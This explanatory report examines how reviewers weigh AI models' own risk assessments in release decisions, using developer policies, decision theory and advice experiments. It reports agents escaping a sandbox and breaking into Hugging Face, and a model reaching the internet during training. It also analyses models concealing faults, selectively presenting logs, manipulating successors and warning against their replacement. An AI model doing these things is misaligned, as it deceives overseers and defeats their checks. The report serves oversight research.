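# How human reviewers weigh an AI system's own risk assessments in deployment decisions

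## Deployment decisions and the forms a model's risk assessment takes

Before an AI developer releases a new model, its staff judge whether the model's risks are acceptable. They use test results, records of how the model behaved in training and trial use, and each other's opinions. Developers have recently begun to also collect risk assessments from the model itself or from another model they built.

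Suppose the tests look acceptable, but when a reviewer asks the model to comment, it says that nobody tested something important. It might say, for instance, that every test lasted an hour or two, while staff plan to let it work on the company's training code for days at a time. The reviewer can order the missing test and delay the release, release the model with long unattended runs switched off, or decide that language models tend to find some fault in any document and go ahead. How much the remark should count depends partly on facts the reviewer can check, such as whether someone did run a long test. It also depends on how often the model's earlier remarks of this kind were right, and there may be no record of that.

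A deployment decision is the choice to release, limit, delay or withhold an AI model, including the choice to let the developer's own staff use it. A reviewer is anyone who judges a model's risk for such a decision. Most experiments on how people use advice concern other tasks, such as guessing the distance between two cities, so applying their findings to AI releases requires care.

### Who prepares, reviews and takes the decision

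Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic's subject matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment, then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints part of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risk that other developers' models already pose.

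A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model on its capabilities, tests and risks. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models together, including those that only staff use, and assesses the safeguards as well as the models. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so many models are released between them. The policy requires a separate published analysis of such a model only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public.

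Developers usually deploy a model internally before releasing it to the public. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff before outside customers, and did the same with Claude Mythos Preview, as it reports in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). A model may therefore have spent weeks writing the developer's code by the time it is released. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. Anthropic's policy also requires it to discuss, in its next Risk Report, whether its decisions on major internal deployments since the previous report still seem reasonable.

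Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The trust can request one at other times. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic ties to a doubling of the pace of AI progress or to models that could replace its entire research staff. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a prospectus amendment of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic found that this particular model had not crossed the threshold, but noted that the assessment was uncertain. The duty to commission a review depends on a model having crossed the threshold,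 so the company-wide finding may not trigger it. The policy leaves such questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

External review can happen without a trigger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the August report's chapter on automated research, along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So a reviewer can accept a developer's estimate of the danger and still dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold that triggers further duties.

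OpenAI divides the path to release into three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments), use by employees, and use by outside customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the company's leadership decides after the advisory group makes a recommendation. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. In September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links the designation to stronger safeguards.

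In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The announcement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and said it was still working on a framework for this. Who prepares the assessments is also in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

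Anthropic's procedure does not require anyone to ask a model for its view, and the policy assigns no weight to a model's answer. However, in its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and says developers should then check whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

### Four things a model can supply

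The most direct form is a model's statement about its own properties. A reviewer asks the model whether it would act differently if it believed nobody was watching, or whether it can recognise a test. The answer is a claim about behaviour across many situations, most of which will never come up in testing. A reviewer can compare it with the results of existing tests, but those tests are often in doubt themselves.

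A confidence figure is a narrower form of risk assessment. A model that has searched a code base for security holes might report 90% confidence that it found all the serious ones. A single figure like this is almost impossible to judge, but over a few hundred tasks with known answers, a reviewer can count how often the model was right when it reported 90% and correct for any consistent overconfidence.

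A model can also raise a risk flag, a specific warning that something may be unsafe, in the middle of a task. An agent running an evaluation might stop to note that half the log files are missing. It does this without being asked, and the flag refers to a particular event that a person can inspect. Automated monitors raise flags as well. In September 2026, during training, an OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder opened the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The flag worked in this case, but if the system had failed to raise one, there would be no such record of the failure.

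Finally, a model can review a draft report about itself or a related model, perhaps with access to the documents behind it, and write down what it thinks is wrong or missing. Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 do this for the August Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a review can contain different kinds of claims. "The draft omits the incident of 3 June" can be checked against records, while "the draft understates the risk" is an opinion, so a human reviewer who trusts every claim equally will trust some too much or others too little.

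Each of the four forms can be a self-assessment or a sibling assessment. A self-assessment is a model's statement about its own faults, reliability or risk. A sibling assessment is a model's statement about the risk of another model from the same developer. A second copy of a model counts as the same model here, even if it has no memory of what the first copy did, because both run on the same trained network.

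A model's assessment of itself and a sibling model's assessment of it need separate treatment because they fail for different reasons. A model might have some access to its own internal states that no outsider has, which would make its self-assessment valuable. But any fault that training introduced may also distort the model's account of that fault. In the worst case, the model is concealing a goal, and its self-assessment fails when the reviewer needs it. A sibling without that goal has no motive to hide it, but it lacks any such internal access and knows only what the reviewer or the developer's systems let it read.

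Sibling models share their training. If that training has taught every model in a family to treat a passed test as proof of safety, the model under review and its sibling will both make this mistake, and a reviewer who counts two opinions in favour of release has only one independent opinion. A sibling may also have a stake in the decision. Anthropic's policy lists among its near-term dangers the possibility that models in use at AI companies manipulate their successors' training, or the evidence people use to judge their safety. The Mythos 5 review involved both self-assessment and assessment of a sibling, since the August report's chapter on misalignment centres on Mythos 5 and a second model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

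### Internal evidence

A reviewer who doubts a model's answer can ask to see what lies behind it. Internal evidence is the general name for this material, and it comes in several kinds:

- Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the working that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. The text can be incomplete, so a clean page of reasoning is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.
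- Activity logs record what the model did: the commands it ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. They settle whether an action took place and often leave the reason open.
- Training records show which tasks the model practised, what the scoring rewarded and what odd behaviour turned up along the way. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened its training tasks in advance for reward hacks, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the job. It found and fixed numerous problems and acknowledges that it missed others.
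- Activation measurements are readings of the numbers inside the network while it processes text. A probe is a small program that has learned to recognise a pattern in those numbers, for example one that tends to accompany deception.
- Monitoring and incident records list what the automated monitors flagged and how staff responded.
- Checkpoints are saved copies of the model from different points in training. With these a reviewer can run new tests, and can see when a behaviour first appeared.

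The public sees only as much of this material as the developer chooses to publish, but outside evaluators may see much more. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and it offers assessors checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that Apollo Research will also see flagged behaviours and records of interventions.

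Much of the evidence also passes through other models before a person reads it. In the OpenAI system that Business Today describes, probes scan the activations, reviewer models then examine reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a human needs to step in. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity through this system, it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident and with knowledge of it. A person who receives only the alert and a model's summary is relying on that model's assessment, and the model may be related to the one under review. To see the evidence itself, the person would have to open the transcript.

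### Measuring how much a reviewer moves

Research on advice has a standard measure of influence. A person, whom researchers call the judge, writes down a first estimate alone, then sees an advisor's estimate, then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advisor that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

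A reviewer might put the chance of a serious fault in a model at 5%, then revise it to 11% after seeing the model's own estimate of 25%. The reviewer has moved 6 of a possible 20 points, so the weight given to the model's estimate is 6/20, or 0.30. Equivalently, the final figure combines 70% of the reviewer's first estimate with 30% of the model's (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 11). A weight of 0 would mean that the reviewer ignored the model's estimate, and a weight of 1 that the reviewer adopted it outright.

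The number measures influence, but whether 0.30 was the right amount depends on how accurate the two estimates are. The number also doesn't show whether the change in the reviewer's estimate affected the decision. A change from 5% to 11% stops the release if the company refuses to release any model with more than a 10% chance of a serious fault, but makes no difference if the limit is 20%.

The weight also depends on the scale, which matters when probabilities are small. Many forecasters think in odds, where a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 10% to 18%. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the reviewer in the example has moved 46% of the way to the model's estimate. Neither figure is wrong, but a comparison between two studies has to use the same scale for both. The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. The measure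 therefore can't show whether a reviewer who had already arrived at 25% became more confident in that estimate after seeing the model's figure, though the increase may be large.

A model's influence on a reviewer is harder to measure when its advice contains no number. A warning such as "this was not tested" gives the reviewer no estimate to move towards, so researchers cannot calculate what share of the distance the reviewer moved. They can still ask for a probability before and after the warning, or count how often reviewers change their decision. A written argument is even harder to score. A reviewer may order another test because of the argument but keep their risk estimate at 5%, in which case the argument gets a weight of zero despite its large effect on the deployment decision. And if the reviewer confirms a fact that the argument points to, they then rely on the fact itself, and the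 model's credibility hardly matters.

A reviewer can judge a model's yes-or-no warnings by the model's hit rate and false alarm rate. The hit rate is how often the model warns when a fault is present, and the false alarm rate is how often it warns when the fault is absent. For example, engineers might prepare 100 versions of a model and build a serious fault into 20 of them. If the model warns about 16 of those 20, its hit rate is 80%. If it also warns about 8 of the 80 sound versions, its false alarm rate is 10%. A reviewer needs both figures because a model that objects to every release has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so its objections give no information about whether a fault is present.

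Engineers can work out these rates in a laboratory because they know where they put the faults. Real releases are few, and a developer that withholds a model after a warning may never learn whether the fault was there. The warning about a missing test is also harder to score because it can be right in two senses: nobody ran the test, and running it would have found a serious fault. Reviewers can check the first in the test records, but they have to run the test to check the second. A model that mostly names real but harmless gaps would score well on the first and poorly on the second.

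## How much weight a warning deserves in theory

The right weight for an AI system's estimate depends on how accurate the system and the reviewer each are, and on how often they make the same mistake. In the 1960s, researchers worked out the best weight to use when combining two forecasts. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits Reid, and Bates and Granger, with the first general model. That forecasting model covers an easier case than a deployment decision, because both sources are honest and neither is consistently too high or too low.

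### Two honest estimates

Suppose a reviewer and a model each estimate what percentage of sabotage attempts a company's monitors would catch. Let r be the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors (roughly the size of a typical miss) and a the standard deviation of the model's. Let c be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the reviewer gives the model's estimate a weight of w, the variance of the final error is

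(1 − w)²r² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)·c·r·a

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (r² − c·r·a) / (r² + a² − 2c·r·a)

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes, derives this formula and adds that the best mix is always at least as accurate as the better source. The formula assumes that neither source has a consistent bias, but a reviewer who knows that the model's estimates are 5 points too high on average can subtract 5 points before combining the two.

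If the reviewer and the model are equally accurate, w is 0.5 whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1. Researchers often treat 0.5 as the proper weight for advice, but *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, notes that this is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as the person's own estimate. Suppose the reviewer's and the model's errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 points. The model's estimate then deserves a weight of 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2, which reduces the standard deviation of the final error from 10 points to about 8.9. Weighting the two estimates equally would instead raise it to about 11.2, a worse result than ignoring the model.

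If the correlation is 0.5, the numerator becomes 100 − 0.5 × 10 × 20, which is zero, so the model's estimate deserves no weight. This correlation would arise if the model copied the reviewer's estimate and added random noise, and averaging an estimate with a noisy copy of itself only adds error. If the reviewer instead misses by 20 points and the model by 10, the same correlation gives the model's estimate a weight of 1, because the reviewer's estimate is now equivalent to a noisy copy of the model's.

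The weight in the first case turns negative when the correlation exceeds 0.5. At 0.7 it is −0.18, which means the reviewer should move away from the model's estimate. Few reviewers should try this, because the formula is optimal only for someone who knows the variances and the covariance. *Combining forecasts* (1990), a later article with the same title as Clemen's, notes that in practice people have to estimate them. A small error in c could make the negative weight harmful.

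Combining two sources whose errors are moderately correlated can still improve accuracy when the sources are about equally good. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces an example from Bates and Granger, in which two statistical models predicted how many miles airline passengers would fly in each month of 1953. The models' mean squared errors were 196 and 188, while averaging their predictions gave an error of 150. If neither model was biased, these figures imply an error correlation of about 0.56. With uncorrelated errors, the averaged predictions would have had a mean squared error of 96.

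### When both opinions rest on the same tests

A reviewer's first opinion of a new model usually rests on test results, and a model from the same family may have written, run or graded those tests. If that family tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, this tendency affects the reviewer's estimate twice, first through the tests and again when the reviewer asks the model for its view.

In this example, a flaw in the tests contributes a standard deviation of 8 points to the reviewer's error and the reviewer's own misreading contributes 6, for a total of 10 (64 + 36 = 100). The model's error includes the same flaw plus larger errors of its own, for a total of 20. The shared flaw produces a correlation of 64/200, or 0.32, between the two errors, which lowers the model's weight from 0.2 to about 0.1. If the reviewer read the tests perfectly and the flaw accounted for all 10 points, the correlation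 would be 0.5 and the weight zero.

Nobody has published the correlation between reviewers' errors and those of the models they consult. There is evidence on how correlated models' errors are with each other, which matters when one model's tests shape the first opinion and another model then comments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grow more similar as they become more capable. If that trend has continued, a developer's newest models are the least independent of each other.

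*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a figure that fits the formula more directly. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human range comes from other research. Also, an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster miss in the same direction, which raises the correlation even among people who reason independently. But these three models come from different companies, and models from the same company probably make more similar errors.

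High correlation also limits what a reviewer gains by asking more models. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) shows that n equally accurate sources whose errors all correlate at c are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1.3. At 0.2, three are worth about 2.1, and the limit is 5. One person who worked from different evidence may therefore add more than another ten models would.

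### Yes-or-no warnings

When a warning doesn't include a probability, a reviewer can use the model's hit rate and false alarm rate to revise an estimate of the risk with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and the reviewer can't tell them apart from the rest. Before seeing any self-assessments, the reviewer puts each model's risk at 5%. The self-assessments have a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so 30 of the 50 faulty models and 95 of the 950 sound ones produce warnings. Since 30 of these 125 warnings come from faulty models, a warning raises the risk to 24%. The other 875 models include 20 faulty ones, so the absence of a warning lowers the risk to about 2.3%.

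The calculation is shorter in odds. A 5% risk is odds of 1 to 19. A faulty model is six times as likely to warn as a sound one (60% against 10%), so a warning multiplies the odds by 6, the likelihood ratio. The odds become 6 to 19, a risk of 24%. A reviewer who complains that the model is usually wrong when it warns is correct, since about three in four warnings are false alarms, but releasing a model with a 24% chance of being faulty may still be a mistake.

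In experiments, people usually give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who treats a warning this way might give the evidence only 0.4 of its full weight, which means raising the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.4. A ratio of 6 then becomes about 2.05, and the risk rises to roughly 10% instead of 24%. If the company stops any release with a risk above 15%, this reviewer would let the release proceed, while a reviewer who gave the warning full weight would stop it.

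Reviewers can set a limit on the risk they accept by comparing the cost of a delay with the cost of releasing a faulty model. Suppose a delay costs D whether or not the model is faulty, and gives engineers time to find and repair any fault. Releasing a faulty model costs H. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected cost of release is p × H, so delay is cheaper when p is greater than D/H. If a delay costs $3 million and releasing a faulty model costs $20 million, the limit is 15%.

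These costs also show how much a reviewer loses by discounting warnings. Releasing all 1,000 models would cause $1 billion in harm (50 × $20 million). A reviewer who delays the 125 models that gave a warning spends $375 million on delays and still incurs $400 million in harm from the 20 faulty models that gave none, which saves $225 million overall. A reviewer who counts only 0.4 of the evidence saves none of this, because a warning raises their risk estimate only to 10%, which is too low for them to delay a model.

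The limit depends on the assumptions. If a delay uncovers only half of the faults, it prevents half as much harm, so the limit doubles to 30% and a warning that raises the risk to 24% no longer justifies the delay. If the fault could do a thousand times as much harm as the delay, the limit is 0.1%. A 5% risk is then far too high even before the model's assessment, and the 2.3% risk that remains when the model gives no warning is still too high. For catastrophic faults, a model's warning may be less useful for deciding whether to delay release than for deciding where to look for the fault.

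### Doubts about the hit rate and the false alarm rate

A reviewer who ends up near 10% may have a good reason. Suppose the hit rate is known to be 60%, but the false alarm rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, because nobody has tested this model on enough sound systems. The chance that a sound model warns is then 30%, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the warning raises the risk to 9.5%. This reviewer has used all of the evidence, but the result is so close to that of the reviewer who discounted it that an observer could not tell them apart by their final estimates. If someone later measured the false alarm rate at 10%, the reviewer who used all of the evidence should move to 24%, and the difference would become visible.

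Shared blind spots affect yes-or-no warnings too. Suppose engineers build 100 faulty versions of a model. The tests catch 80 of them, and the model warns about 60, which gives the hit rate of 60%. If a model from the same family ran the tests, most of the warnings may be about versions the tests also caught. For example, the model might warn about 54 of those 80 but only 6 of the 20 that the tests missed. A model that comes up for release has normally passed its tests, so the relevant hit rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a warning then raises the estimated risk from 5% to about 14%, just under the limit.

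The same problem arises when a sibling model repeats a warning. If the sibling has the same hit rate and false alarm rate and its errors are independent, the second warning multiplies the odds by 6 again, raising the risk to 65%. If the sibling always gives the same answer as the first model, the risk stays at 24%. A reviewer who gets two matching warnings needs to know whether the second model used information that the first did not.

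### Advisors who may not be candid

The discussion so far has assumed a model that makes mistakes but does not mislead anyone. A model may also lean towards one decision. It is unclear whether language models have interests in the ordinary sense, but the theory applies even if a model has only a tendency, such as giving answers that lead to its own release because training rewarded something similar.

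Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender who sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects both. They showed that when the two have different preferences, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

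Suppose, for example, that the true risk is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The model has the exact number and does best when the reviewer's estimate is 10 points below it. If the reviewer believed exact figures, the model would report 30 when the true risk was 40. The reviewer would learn to add 10, the model would start reporting 20, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. The words "low" and "high" can still be informative if "low" means below 70 and "high" means above it. A reviewer who hears "low" estimates 35, the middle of the range from 0 to 70, and one who hears "high" estimates 85. When the true risk is 70, the best estimate for the model is 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so either word serves it equally well. Below 70 it does better with "low" and above 70 with "high", so it never gains by using the wrong word.

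The reviewer has learned something, but "low" now covers every risk up to 70. The dividing line rises as the model's preferences move away from the reviewer's. At a gap of 25 points, the line reaches 100, so the model calls every risk "low" and the reviewer learns nothing from the label. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a sender and listener with the same interests can communicate everything, but messages between direct opponents carry no information, which economists call babbling.

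Communication works much better when the speaker can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose box may hold up to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully says it holds at least six, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Sellers who expect this reasoning disclose everything. By the same logic, a reviewer who knows that a developer ran ten safety tests but receives only nine results should assume that the tenth went badly.

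Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and stated the demanding condition it depends on, which is that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. A reviewer who doesn't know how many tests took place cannot draw the conclusion about the tenth. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of information, and found an equilibrium in which the seller shows the most favourable ones. A reviewer with an afternoon to read a model's summary of several thousand transcripts is in much the same position.

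*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a range. A model's risk assessment usually contains some of each. "I would not behave differently if nobody were watching" is close to cheap talk, while anyone with the test records can check "no test ran for longer than two hours." Grossman discusses warranties against breakdown as a remedy for unverifiable quality, since they are expensive for sellers of bad goods. A model can't offer a warranty because it has no money to refund. Its developer could make a comparable promise, such as to withdraw the model after a specified kind of incident, but that would show the developer's confidence without making the model's own statements more credible.

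*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis as the chapter on advice, argues that discounting looks more reasonable when some advisors may mislead. In a very small experiment, people gave advice they had rated as honest a weight of 0.67 if the advisor was described as always helpful, and 0.48 if the advisor might sometimes mislead them. Software produced both sets of advice in the same way, so in this case the suspicion made the participants less accurate.

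### Why reassurances and warnings need different treatment

Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so a neutral signal doesn't change any beliefs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are faulty, and faulty and sound models both warn 30% of the time. Then 15 faulty models and 285 sound ones give a warning. Faulty models make up 15 of those 300, or 5%, which is the reviewer's initial estimate. A warning may be detailed, eloquent and even true of the model in question, but receiving it gives the reviewer no reason to change that estimate.

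The table applies Bayes' rule to several kinds of model, starting each time from a risk of 5%. The rates are illustrative.

| How the model behaves | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Risk after a warning | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports faults fairly well | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Leans towards release | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% |
| Sounds cautious about everything | 90% | 60% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
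| Warns equally often, faulty or sound | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Conceals its faults | 5% | 10% | 2.6% | 5.3% |

Concealment mainly makes reassurances less reliable. If 10 of the 50 faulty models in the earlier example hide their fault and never warn, while the other 40 still warn 60% of the time, a warning raises the risk to 20% instead of 24%, and silence lowers it to 3.0% instead of 2.3%. Those changes are small, but models that hide their fault make up a larger share of the faulty models that stay silent (10 of 26) than of all faulty models (10 of 50). If models are more likely to deliberately conceal the most harmful faults, as they well might be, the average harm from a faulty model is higher in the group that gave no warning.

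A mistaken reassurance can also do harm that a mistaken warning usually does not, because it removes the reason to check. A mistaken warning leads to a delay or some hours of checking, and the check often settles the matter. Suppose the tests went badly and the reviewer starts at a risk of 20%, above the limit of 15%. If the model reports faults at the rates in the first row of the table, the absence of a warning lowers the risk to 10% and the company can release the model. But if a faulty model is as likely as a sound one to give no warning, the risk is still 20% and the company should have waited.

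Warnings can also mislead. A model might warn against releasing a successor that would replace it, or issue so many warnings that reviewers stop reading them. A sensible rule is to let a warning start an inquiry fairly easily, but to let a reassurance cancel one only if the model has a measured record of reporting faults of that kind.

### Warnings against the speaker's interest

People tend to believe testimony that damages the witness who gives it. By the same reasoning, a warning from a model that leans towards release would deserve extra credit, because the warning counts against release. This argument works for the model in the second row of the table. That model rarely warns, and almost never when it is sound, so a warning raises the estimated risk to 51%. The warning is credible because the false alarm rate is only 1%, and the model's leaning matters only because it keeps that rate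 low.

Training can remove this effect. Developers often reward models for admitting uncertainty and mentioning limitations, and human raters may prefer answers that sound modest. A warning then has no downside for the model and may resemble answers that scored well in training. The third row describes a model like this. It warns about 90% of faults, the highest rate in the table, but also about 60% of sound systems, so a warning raises the estimated risk from 5% to only 7.3%. The absence of a warning is more informative because this model warns about most systems, but only if it isn't hiding anything.

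A reviewer therefore cannot judge a warning's credibility solely from the fact that it argues against release. Reviewers could show the model reports on systems that engineers know to be sound and count how often its responses include objections. If it recommends longer tests for nine out of ten of these systems, the same recommendation for the system under review is weak evidence of danger. An objection specific to that system, such as one citing the date its monitoring was switched off, is less likely to be a habitual response. Researchers would need to measure whether current models' remarks about themselves resemble the first row or the third.

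### What checkable evidence adds

Suppose the model warns that an activity log shows an agent disabling a monitor. Assume such an event appears in half of the logs from faulty models and 1% of the logs from sound ones. If the reviewer opens the log and finds the event, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the risk rises from 5% to 72%. This figure would be the same even if the model often lied, as long as it could not have altered the log and did not pick that log out from many others.

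A reviewer who has read the log should not count the warning as separate evidence, because the warning was based on the log. Multiplying the log's likelihood ratio of 50 by the warning's 6 would overstate the risk, putting it at 94%. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines the general problem of experts whose opinions depend on shared information. A reviewer and a model that have read the same file are a simple case. The warning adds evidence only if the model also used information that the reviewer hasn't seen.

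Selection is harder to correct for. Suppose the model searched 200 logs and reported the worst. If 1% of a sound model's logs contain the event, and the logs are independent of each other, 87% of sound models will have at least one such log among 200, as will nearly every faulty model. Even though the reviewer has verified the event, the likelihood ratio is now only about 1.15, and the risk rises from 5% to just under 6%. A model biased towards release could instead present three clean logs out of 200. In both cases the reviewer needs either to know how many logs there were and how the model chose among them, or to open a random sample. The model is almost certainly faulty if about 100 of the 200 logs contain the event, and almost certainly sound if about two do.

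Milgrom's condition that the listener can tell when something is missing applies here too. A reviewer with a complete index of the logs, kept by a system the model cannot edit, can see that log 41 is missing and ask for it. Without an index, the model or the developer can leave out log 41 without the reviewer noticing. A list of which records exist may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than a longer explanation from the model.

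## Experiments on how people weigh advice from other people

Psychologists have measured the weight of advice since the 1990s, usually with the judge-advisor experiment, in which people answer a question before and after seeing someone else's estimate. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, credit the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues collected, people moved on average 39% of the way to the advisor's estimate, less than the usual benchmark of 50%, but the amount varied widely between people and situations.

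### The judge-advisor experiment

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates 15 questions about the dates of historical events. For each question, they typed a best estimate and a range they were 95% sure contained the answer. They then saw each question again, with their earlier estimate next to one from another student, and gave a final answer.

In Yaniv's sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the participant answered 1905 and "advisor K" said 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so giving the advice a weight of 0.48 would have produced the right year. A participant who gave it a weight of 0.27, the average in this experiment, would have changed the answer to 1885.

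The computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 answers that other students had given earlier. The advisor changed with every question, so no advisor could build up a track record, and participants never saw the correct dates. Participants earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

Participants had little reason to prefer their own answers. Their first estimates were off by 56 years on average, and the advisors' estimates were off by 50. Yet 28 of the 30 participants gave advice an average weight below 0.5. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best possible weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44. The gap between 0.44 and the 0.27 that participants gave directly measures egocentric discounting, the tendency to give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

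Participants lost little accuracy by discounting advice. Advice reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Hearing a second opinion mattered more than the exact weight participants gave it. The exact weight can matter more in a deployment decision, where a small difference can move a reviewer's estimate across the company's limit.

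In an earlier, similar experiment, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000, *Advice Taking in Decision Making*) showed participants the correct date after each final answer. According to Yaniv, the results were much the same, so a session of feedback did not stop participants from discounting advice. People distinguished good advisors from poor ones but discounted both. They also formed opinions of advisors quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If reviewers treat AI systems the same way, a model could lose more influence from a few early false alarms than it would gain from an equal number of correct warnings.

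### Knowledge, distance and importance

Yaniv's next two experiments varied how far the advice was from the participant's first estimate. In one, with 48 people, the computer picked real answers from earlier participants that were on average 24, 50 or 94 years away. In the other, with 76 people, it generated advice that was 15 to 75 years earlier or later than that estimate. Yaniv split each group in half by the accuracy of their first estimates.

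| Participants and type of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable, real answers | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable, real answers | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| More knowledgeable, made-up advice | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Less knowledgeable, made-up advice | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more knowledgeable participants gave distant advice the least weight. This may be sensible, since someone whose own answers are usually close to the truth can take a large disagreement as a sign that the advisor is wrong. Distant advice still moved their estimates further than near advice did, by about 16 years (a weight of 0.17 on advice 94 years away) compared with 8 years. But an expert reviewer who puts a risk at 2% when a model's estimate is 40% faces the kind of large disagreement in which these participants discounted advice most, and in which a correct warning would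 be most valuable.

Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. Half of the made-up advice pointed towards the true date, and they gave that half more weight. When the advice was far from their own estimate, the knowledgeable group gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 if it pointed away.

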